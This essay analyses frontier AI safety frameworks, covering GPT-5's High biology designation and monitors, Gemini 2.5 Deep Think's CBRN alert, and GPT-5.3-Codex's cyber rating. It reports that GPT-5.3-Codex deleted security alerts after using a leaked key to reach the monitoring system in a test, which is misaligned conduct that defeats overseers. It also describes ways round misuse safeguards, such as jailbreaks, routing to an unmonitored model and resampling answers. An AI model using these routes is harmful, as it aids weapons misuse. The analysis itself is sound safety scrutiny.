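In the introduction to its system card, OpenAI wrote that it had decided to treat "gpt-5-thinking as High capability". Later it referred to treating "this launch" as High, and then to "the release of gpt-5-thinking". Its wording about ChatGPT agent in July had been just as loose, but little depended on it then. In August, the wording affected whether the designation covered gpt-5-main, the model that answered most questions. The narrower reading, that OpenAI designated only gpt-5-thinking, fits the card better, because OpenAI names that model both where it announces the decision and where it explains the safeguards.

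The safeguards covered slightly more models than the High designation did. OpenAI wrote that its system-level protections covered all traffic to gpt-5-thinking, gpt-5-thinking-pro (the same model with extra computation) and gpt-5-thinking-mini. For these protections, it reused the two-stage monitor it had built for ChatGPT agent, without testing the monitor again. OpenAI never designated gpt-5-thinking-mini as High, but it gave the mini model the same biology training, monitoring and account checks as the full one. The list of covered models doesn't include gpt-5-main, its mini version, or gpt-5-thinking-nano, an even smaller reasoning model offered to developers.

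OpenAI did not distinguish between the reasoning and fast models in its security controls, which it described as protecting the weights "used to power the GPT-5 models".

The biology training seems to have worked fairly well. Gpt-5-thinking responded safely to 92.1% of the hard prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs, and its mini version to 93.6%, compared with 82.9% for o3. Both also did better than ChatGPT agent had in July. OpenAI gives no figure for gpt-5-main on these prompts.

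### Readiness for later updates

OpenAI again had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking had reached the High threshold, and it wrote that the model "remains on the cusp". Its main reason for the designation was to be ready for future updates to the model, which might be more capable, whereas in July it had cited a run of small improvements.

This is a sensible reason to switch on safeguards. They take time to get right, and a company that waits until a test result requires them will still be fixing them when it most needs them to work. But this reason has little to do with gpt-5-thinking itself, since a developer could give it for designating any model it plans to improve.

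SecureBio ran each of its question sets ten times and found gpt-5-thinking about level with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, so the test results don't give another reason for the designation.

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text-only questions | 46.0% | 44.8% | not given |
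| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | not given |

The simple average of the five rows is 47.3% for gpt-5-thinking and 47.7% for o3. SecureBio also compared the helpful-only versions and found gpt-5-thinking seven points ahead of o3 in molecular biology and three points behind on human pathogens. The two scored 0.825 and 0.830 on a long virology design task, and gpt-5-thinking did somewhat worse at programming a laboratory robot, with 0.15 against 0.22.

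OpenAI's own tests had similar results. On the questions about tacit knowledge, o3 was still the best model, and ChatGPT agent with browsing was still the best at fixing published laboratory protocols. The new model came first on TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists wrote down procedures they had used themselves and then introduced errors. It beat o3 by one percentage point, which is fewer than two of the test's 156 questions.

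On this evidence, gpt-5-thinking was about as dangerous in biology as o3, so if one deserved the precaution, both did. Stein-Perlman had made a similar objection about o3-pro. OpenAI's readiness argument answers the objection, since the company planned to update gpt-5-thinking and was moving on from o3, but only by making the designation depend on the company's plans as well as the model's capabilities.

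OpenAI also planned to combine the fast model and the reasoning model into a single model "in the near future". It would then have to either apply gpt-5-thinking's designation to the combined model, including its quick answers, or explain why the designation did not apply.

### What OpenAI published about the fast model

OpenAI reported many safety results for gpt-5-main, including on disallowed content, flattery, jailbreaks and factual errors, but its written account of the threshold tests gives no results for that model. The biology discussion covers gpt-5-thinking and its pro setting, with o3 and ChatGPT agent for comparison, and the cybersecurity discussion adds gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI came closest to a judgment on gpt-5-main when it stated that "the gpt-5 model series" does not meet the High threshold for cybersecurity. It made no equivalent statement about biology.

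The Preparedness Framework covers releases with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. OpenAI may have tested gpt-5-main and found nothing worth reporting, or it may have judged that a successor to GPT-4o had no plausible chance of reaching High. Either would be defensible, but OpenAI could have stated which it was in one sentence of the card.

Other results in the card suggest that gpt-5-main was the weaker model, though not by every measure. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, it scored 25.5%, while gpt-5-thinking scored 46.2% and gpt-5-thinking-mini 40.3%. But on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts, gpt-5-main got 46% right without web access, about twice the 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, a model to which OpenAI did apply its biology monitor. Neither test measures help with a biological weapon. HealthBench is probably the better measure of a model's ability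 to give complicated advice, but some of the help that a novice needs is factual.

It is also risky to infer a smaller model's dangerous abilities from tests of a larger one in the same family. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, gpt-5-thinking-mini did noticeably better than gpt-5-thinking. Without help, the full model completed none of the five scenarios, while the mini version completed one of them in two of its 30 attempts. When OpenAI supplied a rough plan, the mini version became the first model to break into the simulated online retailer. OpenAI attributed this to differences in how the two models construct their solutions.

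gpt-5-main had some protection, because OpenAI used a method called safe-completion training on both its reasoning and its chat models. Older models learned either to comply or to refuse, but this method trains a model to give as much help as it safely can. For a dual-use question, that may mean explaining a principle and leaving out the laboratory details. Given what OpenAI wrote in June about its monitors, some monitoring may well have applied to gpt-5-main too, but OpenAI didn't include that model in the coverage it cited when it argued that its safeguards were sufficient.

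### Parallel computation

OpenAI took the opposite approach with gpt-5-thinking-pro, which it sold to subscribers on its most expensive plan as GPT-5 pro. This was gpt-5-thinking run with parallel test-time compute, a setting in which the model works on several attempts at the same problem at once. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High "regardless of whether it is run inside or outside" that setting, so for these weights the designation applied to the model, not only to the setting.

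OpenAI did not repeat most safety tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for the pro version. It did run its biological evaluations on both, because the model was near the High threshold and parallel computation can raise some scores.

*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review of the launch by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that this was backwards and that OpenAI should use the pro version for every Preparedness test that isn't under time pressure. The framework requires nearly the same thing, since testers are supposed to use the highest-capability tier of system settings. OpenAI at least partly met this standard in biology. In cybersecurity, it ran its simulated network attacks on gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini and did not include a pro version in the comparison.

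The idea of strong proxies also makes it easy to release a pro version with no published tests. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv describes accidentally spending $6,000 of a colleague's computing budget by running a set of biology research questions on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. The pro version did much better. Parv looked for safety results to compare with this and found none, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 without a system card. He guessed that for about two months the best model in the world at dual-use biology tasks had no published safety tests.

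OpenAI could reply that a pro version has the same weights as a model it has already assessed, and so has the same designation and safeguards. That is a good answer to the worry that nobody had put protections in place, but it doesn't tell an outsider how close the system is to the next threshold. In the discussion under Parv's post, a commenter quoted an earlier remark by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about the missing card for o3-pro. Brundage complained that companies call these documents *system* cards precisely because more than the model matters.

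By April 2026, OpenAI had moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as "the same underlying model" with parallel test-time compute, and again generally treats the ordinary model's results as strong proxies for the pro version's. But OpenAI now tested the pro version separately where it judged that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

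The separate tests were worth running. On the tacit knowledge questions, GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' consensus of 80% once OpenAI excluded refusals, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. In biochemistry, OpenAI compared both with the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking:

| Model | Biochemistry score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 30.97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.32% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.26% |

Moving to the new model added 1.35 points, and turning on parallel computation added another 6.94, about five times as much. OpenAI had decided beforehand that a 30% jump between models would call for further investigation. It counts this in percentage points, so GPT-5.5 Pro was far below the threshold. Relative to GPT-5.4 Thinking's score, though, GPT-5.5 Pro improved by 27%, close to the threshold.

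The biochemistry questions cover general knowledge that correlates with biological risk, so a gain on them doesn't show that GPT-5.5 Pro would be much more useful for making a weapon. The gain is still evidence that results from the standard setting can be a poor proxy for what a near-threshold model can do in other settings. OpenAI avoids this problem at High by extending the designation to every setting, so the safeguards already apply. The problem would matter more for a model that scored just below High in its standard setting.

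### The first High model in the API

GPT-5 was also the first release in which OpenAI offered a model designated High in biology through its API. ChatGPT agent had been available only in OpenAI's own product, where the company deals directly with the user. Over the API, requests come from a developer, who may have thousands of customers. If somebody asks for help with a pathogen, OpenAI may not be able to tell whether the developer or one of those customers is responsible.

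To separate them, OpenAI introduced a field called safety_identifier, where a developer can enter a code identifying an individual end user. If OpenAI detects misuse, it can withhold that user's output until its monitor has checked it, interrupt an answer partway through, or reject all the user's future requests. The field was optional, but OpenAI said it would recommend it to developers whose traffic repeatedly included harmful biological requests, and might cut off those who declined.

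Under *Safety checks*, OpenAI's current guide for developers, an organisation that repeatedly reaches a high risk level gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, it loses access to GPT-5. If a developer supplies identifiers for its users, OpenAI can block a single user instead. OpenAI says that it cannot currently unblock an identifier, and it leaves developers to stop a blocked person from opening another account. Identifiers are still "recommended but not required".

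This arrangement relies on the developer's honesty. A company with one bad customer has a good reason to identify that customer, because it could otherwise lose its own access, but a malicious developer can make up any number of identifiers. For that case, OpenAI said it also looks for signs that developers are trying to get around the safeguards, and may ask developers for payment or identity information before they can use gpt-5-thinking or its mini version.

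OpenAI has agreed not to keep the model's outputs for some business customers. It still screens those outputs for biological and chemical risk and can act when it detects something. However, a pattern of requests spread over months is harder to reconstruct without the earlier outputs.

Before launch, 19 people with doctorates in biological fields spent ten days trying to break the API's safeguards. In about 380 hours, they reported 46 potential jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of the jailbreaks produced specific, actionable information of practical use for a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked those three. FAR.AI spent 80 hours on the API and found a possible way past the monitor, but this method produced much worse answers. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got past every layer of the safeguards. OpenAI was still patching it when it published the card, and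 again relied on bans to stop a real attacker.

These API safeguards are limited in the same way as the ones in ChatGPT. OpenAI described them for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, but developers could also call the fast model and the nano model. The later guide refers to requests "to GPT-5", which might include all of these models.

### Following one question through the system

Suppose a graduate student is growing a virus for vaccine research. The cells keep dying too early, and she asks ChatGPT how to change her procedure. OpenAI classes detailed help with propagating a virus as high-risk dual use, even for vaccine work, so the model should tell her what generally causes the problem but not give her a corrected protocol.

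What protects against a more detailed answer depends on where her question goes:

| Model | How her question gets there | Biology protections that OpenAI describes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | The router takes it for an ordinary question. | Safe-completion training. OpenAI doesn't list the model under the biology monitor or account checks. |
| gpt-5-thinking | The router judges it complex, or she asks the system to think hard. | Safe-completion training, specific training against actionable dual-use help, the two-stage monitor, and account checks that can lead to a ban. |
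| gpt-5-thinking-pro | She pays for the top plan and selects it. | The same as gpt-5-thinking. |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | She has used up her allowance, and the question needs reasoning. | The same as gpt-5-thinking. |
| gpt-5-main-mini | She has used up her allowance, and the question looks simple. | The same as gpt-5-main. |

If she used a laboratory assistant that another company had built on gpt-5 in the API, her question would go to gpt-5-thinking, and the identifier system would also apply. If that company had chosen gpt-5-chat-latest to save time, her question would go to the fast model.

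The router probably sent many of the hardest biology questions to the protected model, because complexity is one of its routing criteria. But OpenAI's account of the router doesn't list biological risk among those criteria, and the router could fail. In an update copied to Willison's blog (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been down for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". It sounds as though questions meant for the reasoning model were going to the fast one. If so, the fault also put those questions outside the monitor's stated coverage.

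TechRadar's *GPT-5 just got a big new upgrade* (2025) reported in mid-August that users could now choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking. Someone who wanted to avoid the biology monitor could try choosing the fast model, though it reasons less well. How much that matters depends on what gpt-5-main could do in biology, and OpenAI didn't publish that result. The question came up again in May 2026 with GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model that OpenAI did rate.

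OpenAI has since tied some of its checks to the account. Its mid-2026 help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, covers ChatGPT, Codex and the API. In an earlier version, OpenAI explained that a high volume of risky requests could trigger temporary checks on everything a user asked of two GPT-5.6 models, and that activity in Codex could affect ChatGPT. An attacker can't escape checks of this kind by switching products.

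People asked ChatGPT much worse questions than the student's. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2026, which reported that some users had received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees said high school biology students could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. The Journal also reported that OpenAI had lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI's published documents show no such change. The GPT-5 card still has the High designation, and in April 2026 the company wrote that it was "continuing" to treat its newest model as High in biology. The Decoder's summary doesn't specify which GPT-5 model OpenAI downgraded or which one wrote the guides, so the guides could have come from the fast model or from a reasoning model whose monitor missed them.

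## Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025: a reasoning mode that reached a warning level

On 1 August 2025, Google DeepMind launched Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that works on several lines of reasoning at once. Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached a dangerous level of ability with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so it added safeguards. It had concluded that the standard model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was below that level.

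### Critical levels and alerts

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company's counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, was in force in August 2025. Its main thresholds are critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model without extra protection may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause such harm and the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so.

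The threshold, CBRN Uplift Level 1, describes a model that can significantly help a "low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols, and so substantially increase the actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Google measures this help against having no generative AI. It doesn't define "significantly" or "substantially", so the threshold is as vague as OpenAI's High threshold.

Google also sets an alert threshold below each CCL, the kind of buffer Karnofsky recommended. The alert should go off when a model might reach the CCL before the next round of tests. Google then has to assess how close the model is, analyse the risk, and draw up a response plan for a senior review body to approve. If the available safeguards look inadequate, the plan may pause deployment or further development.

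Reaching the CCL itself has more definite consequences. Google has to develop safeguards against misuse and write a safety case, an argument that the risk is acceptably low. People outside the project must be able to assess this argument, and Google can't make the model generally available until the review body accepts it.

For CBRN Uplift Level 1, Google also recommends securing the weights at SL2, the second of five security levels, because low-resourced actors are unlikely to be able to steal a model. This reasoning doesn't address the more capable thieves who worried Stein-Perlman.

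Google commits to test its most powerful models regularly, and to test any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. Google DeepMind says its testers try to add scaffolding and "other augmentations" so that they also assess the systems the company is likely to build with the model. By that standard, the testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro should have anticipated something like Deep Think.

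### How Deep Think differed from Gemini 2.5 Pro

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Deep Think used a new way of running the model, called "parallel thinking", to test several hypotheses at once. Google trained it further with new reinforcement learning techniques, which reward a model for good results, on data about multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. Google also gave the model a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems.

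The extra training means that Deep Think almost certainly didn't run on the same weights as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google doesn't specify whether the training started from the finished Pro model, or how much of the improvement came from training and how much from parallel thinking. The improvement was large:

| Test, without tools | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 21.6% | 34.8% |
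| AIME 2025 (a school mathematics competition) | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 74.2% | 87.6% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 31.6% | 60.7% |

Google also had a stronger version of Deep Think, which reached the gold medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad but took hours to produce its solutions. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reports that only selected mathematicians and researchers received it. The card covers the version released to the public, which is faster and performs at bronze medal level.

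### Why more attempts help

A language model's output is partly random, so the same weights can fail at a problem once and solve it the next time. Parallel test-time compute, the setting behind GPT-5 pro, picks or combines the results of several attempts, which can improve performance without changing the weights.

If a model solves a task 10% of the time, the chance that twelve independent attempts all fail is 0.9¹², or about 28%. At least one attempt therefore succeeds about 72% of the time. In general, if the chance of success is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

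| Chance of success in one attempt | At least one success in 12 attempts | At least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 39% |
| 10% | 72% | 99% |
| 50% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. If a model always solves a tenth of the problems in a set and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 10%, but twelve attempts at each problem still solve only 10% of them. A model that never learned a fact about a virus will probably lack it in all twelve attempts.

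The calculation also assumes that the system or its user can identify a correct answer. If the system picks one of its twelve answers at random, its success rate falls back to 10%. If it picks a correct answer half the time when there is one, the rate is 36%. Picking is easy in programming, where a computer can run the code, and fairly easy in some mathematics. It is much harder for a laboratory protocol, because the only sure check may be weeks of lab work and a novice would struggle to judge which of twelve protocols is right. The 72% is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast for the kind of help that CBRN thresholds concern.

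Google DeepMind doesn't disclose how many lines of thought Deep Think pursues or how it chooses between them. The card's Olympiad score for Deep Think is for a single answer, while the other models' scores, from the website MathArena, are for the best of 32. Even with 32 attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%. This suggests that either the extra training mattered a great deal or Deep Think is far better at using its parallel attempts than the procedure that picked among Pro's.

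Google's safety tests also allowed repeated attempts. In cybersecurity, Google counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of several tries, up to 50 for some of the hardest. This method suits capture-the-flag challenges because the model has to obtain a hidden piece of text, so success is obvious. But scoring a standard model on its best of 50 tries already gives it much of the benefit of a parallel mode, which may be one reason Deep Think's advantage over earlier models was modest on these tests. Deep Think completed all 13 of Google's medium-difficulty challenges, the best result so far, but only 3 of the 13 hardest in the same suite.

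### The CBRN finding

Google ran its full set of tests because of what it called "exceptional differences" between Deep Think and the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had already assessed. It concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1, but that it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the critical capability level (CCL) itself. The Decoder roughly reversed which of these was certain, reporting that Deep Think had "crossed a critical threshold" and may have reached the alert.

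The evidence came from several kinds of test, all run without the new safeguards. Deep Think beat the best earlier Gemini model on every multiple-choice benchmark, covering virology, laboratory work and knowledge related to weapons. Google considers such knowledge necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. Deep Think's answers to open-ended questions were often more detailed than earlier models' and sometimes more accurate, and in some areas they were potentially actionable. But it did not consistently get a user through all the steps that usually stop an attacker.

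Google attributes the alert mainly to a red-teaming exercise with eight internal and seven external experts, together with the model's general capabilities. The experts worked through scenarios covering everything a low-resourced attacker would need to do, then estimated how much the model would improve the attacker's chances and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but judged that it gave substantially more help than web searches with some parts of the process.

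Google withheld its attack scenarios to prevent misuse, which is easy to defend, but it published none of the experts' estimates either. Without those estimates, it is hard for an outsider to judge how close Deep Think was to the CCL, because the card's wording would fit an average estimate of either a 5% or a 500% better chance. The experts were also predicting what a novice could do, and Google reports no study with novices.

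Outside testing groups had only interim results at launch. They found that the model showed specific and sometimes actionable technical ability, but also inconsistencies and errors that took expert knowledge to spot. The selection problem therefore applies here too, since more attempts produce more good answers but a low-resourced attacker may not recognise them.

Google based these assessments and the resulting rating on a preliminary version of Deep Think that no user had. It used a slightly different thinking prompt and different settings for handling long answers. Google didn't believe these differences meaningfully affected its conclusions, which is plausible for changes this small.

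### Why Gemini 2.5 Pro got a different rating

Google had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could also produce detailed technical knowledge in biological, radiological and nuclear domains. The AI Agent Index, a database of AI agents hosted at MIT, quotes Google's finding that no current Gemini model "consistently or completely" enabled progress through the key bottleneck stages. Google concluded that Pro had not reached the critical capability level (CCL).

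It used almost the same words about Deep Think's open-ended answers, and this time it left the question open. The models differed, as the multiple-choice scores show, but so did the testing. Google DeepMind says it "additionally carried out" in-depth expert red-teaming for Deep Think, and gives no results from a comparable exercise for Pro. Some of the difference between the two ratings may therefore come from how thoroughly Google tested each model. A fairer comparison would have given the fifteen experts both models without telling them which was which.

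Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the first to reach the alert threshold for cyber uplift, and Deep Think remained at that threshold. Neither reached the CCL. The CBRN warning, however, was new with Deep Think. OpenAI handled parallel computation differently that month by extending GPT-5's biology designation to the pro setting of its reasoning model.

### The precautions

The framework didn't require a safety case for an alert alone. Google wrote one anyway, and its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed it before launch. In effect, Google treated Deep Think as if it had reached the CCL, a precautionary designation much like the one OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent two weeks earlier.

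Google added measures to stop the model giving dangerous answers and limited how much each person could use it. An automated system reviewed usage after the fact and passed suspicious cases to human reviewers, including CBRN experts, who could have accounts disabled. Because this monitoring ran offline, it could be slower and more powerful than a filter that has to keep up with a conversation, but it could not block the first dangerous answer. Google relied on an attacker needing many answers. Red teams kept testing these safeguards, including against universal jailbreaks.

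Google DeepMind published no figures on how well these measures worked, so readers had to take its safety case on trust. OpenAI had published such figures for ChatGPT agent, so readers could criticise its results.

The alert didn't change the protection of the weights either. Google's security was already aligned with SL2, the level it recommends for this CCL.

The card doesn't specify whether the new safeguards also covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. If they didn't, an attacker could ask Pro the same question a dozen times and compare the answers by hand. This would be a poor substitute for Deep Think, since Pro lacked the extra training and the attacker would have to choose among the answers. But it would take little effort and would recover part of what made Deep Think more capable.

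### From a separate model to a setting

Google published a separate model card with results for Deep Think, a fine-tuned version of an existing model. This was something of an exception to the policy reported in Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, in which a Google spokesperson said the company would release a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the model they came from.

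Google described Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as a member of the model family, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) describes Deep Think as "an optional setting" of Gemini 3 Pro that improves complex problem-solving when the model is answering. The index of Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists Gemini 2.5 Deep Think separately but has no entry for any later Deep Think mode.

Google upgraded Deep Think in early 2026. The new version scored 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, up from 34.8% for the 2025 version. Google offered it to Ultra subscribers and, for the first time, to selected researchers, engineers and companies through the API. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on Google's releases that winter, describes looking for the accompanying safety results and at first finding none. It quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group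 Encode, who thought it would be "nuts" to skip a system card after such a jump in capability.

Google's published ratings from this period cover the standard models. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, from a service that tracks companies' terms and policies, quotes Google's February 2026 finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro, like Gemini 3 Pro before it, had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the CCL. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which summarizes the card containing that finding, adds that safeguards remained active for both cybersecurity and CBRN. By then, the standard model had its own CBRN safeguards, so it mattered less whether a user had switched Deep Think on.

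### What the current framework says about modes

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which appeared in April and seems to be the current text, deals with these questions more directly. Under this version, two versions of a model count as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think would probably count as a version of Gemini 2.5, despite its extra training.

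Google fully assesses a new model before its first external release. It reassesses a later version only if it is materially more capable and the increase could undermine Google's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Google typically checks for such an increase after a new round of post-training, which follows the foundational training run. The 2025 Deep Think, with its new reinforcement learning and much higher scores, would very likely have qualified for reassessment.

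A mode that only changes how much computation the model uses involves no post-training run that would prompt the check. Google covers this case mainly through its original tests, in which it now tries to use appropriate "inference compute" to assess systems it is likely to build later. This works if the testers correctly predict how Google will run the model a year later. If a better way to choose between parallel attempts emerges, the old tests may understate what the same weights can do, and retesting would depend on someone noticing.

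Version 3.1 also separates protection of the weights from protection of each release. Google applies security to the weights, and has raised its recommendation for the CBRN level to "2+", with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. That partly answers Stein-Perlman. Safeguards against misuse can depend on the scope of a deployment, so a small private release may need fewer than a public one. Google may skip the full assessment for a handful of trusted testers if its reviewers accept the risk. The slow Deep Think system that went to selected mathematicians in 2025 looks like the sort of release this provision is meant to cover.

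Gemini 4 Argon is the newest Gemini release in Google's index with a full report of this kind. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has chapters for each area of risk. For CBRN, it assesses Argon against both the CCL and a lower "tracked" level, which version 3.1 introduced for significant but less than severe harm. The CBRN and cybersecurity chapters have no separate assessment headed Deep Think.

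Google made another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, generally available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Under version 3.1, Google should assess Carbon as a new model if it came from a different foundational training run than Argon, even though the two share a name. If they came from the same run, Google has to reassess Carbon only if it is enough of an improvement to change the earlier conclusions.

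## GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026: a coding agent treated as High capability in cybersecurity

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a new model for its coding agent Codex and the first model it designated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had not given the general-purpose models in ChatGPT that designation, although one of them did about as well on several outside hacking tests. A month later, it applied the same kind of safeguards to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

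### The coding models that came before

OpenAI had given Codex its own line of models, and their hacking ability had been rising for months. In September 2025, OpenAI found GPT-5-Codex stronger in cybersecurity than its predecessors but below High. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November, was the first model OpenAI trained to use compaction, which lets a model keep working on one task after filling its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once). Compaction helps with hacking because finding a flaw can take many commands.

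The next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was a version of GPT-5.2 that OpenAI had optimised for coding and did not intend to offer in any general chat app. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (18 December 2025) called it "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High. By then, OpenAI was planning for each new model as though it might reach High. Its Safety Advisory Group and leadership decided that GPT-5.2-Codex made too many mistakes to do so, reasoning that someone running large-scale attacks needs a tool that works nearly every time.

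GPT-5.3-Codex followed seven weeks later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but could not rule that out, because the model had passed all three of OpenAI's early-warning tests. This is a better reason for precaution than OpenAI had with gpt-5-thinking, which had scored about the same in biology as a model that OpenAI rated below High.

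### Three skills and three tests

OpenAI looked at past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills. It uses one test for each:

| Skill | Test | How OpenAI scores it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting advanced flaws that matter in practice | Capture-the-flag challenges at a professional level | At least one success in twelve attempts | The tasks are isolated, and their authors scripted the attack paths in advance. |
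| Working consistently, so that an attacker can scale up or avoid detection | CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications | Average success rate of single attempts | It covers only web applications. |
| Automating an attack from start to finish | Cyber range, a set of simulated networks | At least one success in sixteen attempts | The networks have fewer defences and less clutter than real ones. |

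Because of these limitations, OpenAI considers good results on all three tests necessary for a High rating but not sufficient.

Only CVE-Bench measures consistency. A model gets sixteen attempts at a cyber range scenario, so one that succeeds 10% of the time per attempt will still pass about 81% of the time. CVE-Bench tests how often a model fails to exploit flaws that OpenAI's experts consider fairly straightforward. The model gets a general description of its task, but not a description of the flaw or access to the application's source code, so it has to probe the application from outside.

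### How GPT-5.3-Codex did

GPT-5.3-Codex only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the capture-the-flag challenges, but it scored 90% on CVE-Bench, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote in December that GPT-5.2-Codex's result fell short of its threshold, so the threshold lies between those two scores unless OpenAI has since changed it.

Three percentage points is a small difference on which to base a judgment about consistency. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102. Another run could easily have reversed the order. If the difference is real, though, it could matter because it compounds over the steps of an attack. An attack with ten independent steps works 35% of the time if each step has a 90% chance of success, and 25% of the time if each has an 87% chance.

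The cyber range gave OpenAI clearer evidence. OpenAI added four scenarios to the eleven it had used in December and later ran all fifteen on GPT-5.4 Thinking (OpenAI, *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026).

| Model | Passed, of December's 11 scenarios | Passed, of the 4 new scenarios | Combined pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | 0 | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 | Not fully tested | 47% or more |
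| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 0 | 53% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 2 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10 | 1 | 73% |

The combined rates make the improvement look larger than it was on the older scenarios. GPT-5.2-Codex's score fell from 72.7% in December to 53% in February because OpenAI had made the test harder. On December's eleven scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex passed only one more than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a November model that OpenAI had rated below High.

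GPT-5.3-Codex's work in some of the scenarios is more impressive than the number it solved. In one, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program elsewhere on the network, work out how it functioned, and use a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed, but GPT-5.3-Codex did it without help. It was also the first model OpenAI had seen reliably control a machine over an unstable connection, which takes a lot of trial and error.

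In another scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alarms that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the security monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI had left the key there by accident. After OpenAI fixed this, the model tried similar tricks and failed, so OpenAI recorded the scenario as one of the model's three failures.

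### Could people get the same help from ChatGPT?

In February 2026, ChatGPT's general-purpose models were GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) had introduced. Neither was treated as High capability in cybersecurity, since OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first launch at that level.

Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, compared GPT-5.3-Codex with GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex on hacking challenges of its own:

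| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in every category. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex software and the two older models in its own software, which may explain some of the difference. But that also means an outsider could get strong results from GPT-5.2 Thinking by giving it the right tools.

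Irregular also has a harder test, CyScenarioBench, in which a model must plan and carry out a multi-stage attack, stay within constraints and recover when something goes wrong. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges. GPT-5.2 Thinking solved one, and GPT-5.4 Thinking later solved five out of eleven.

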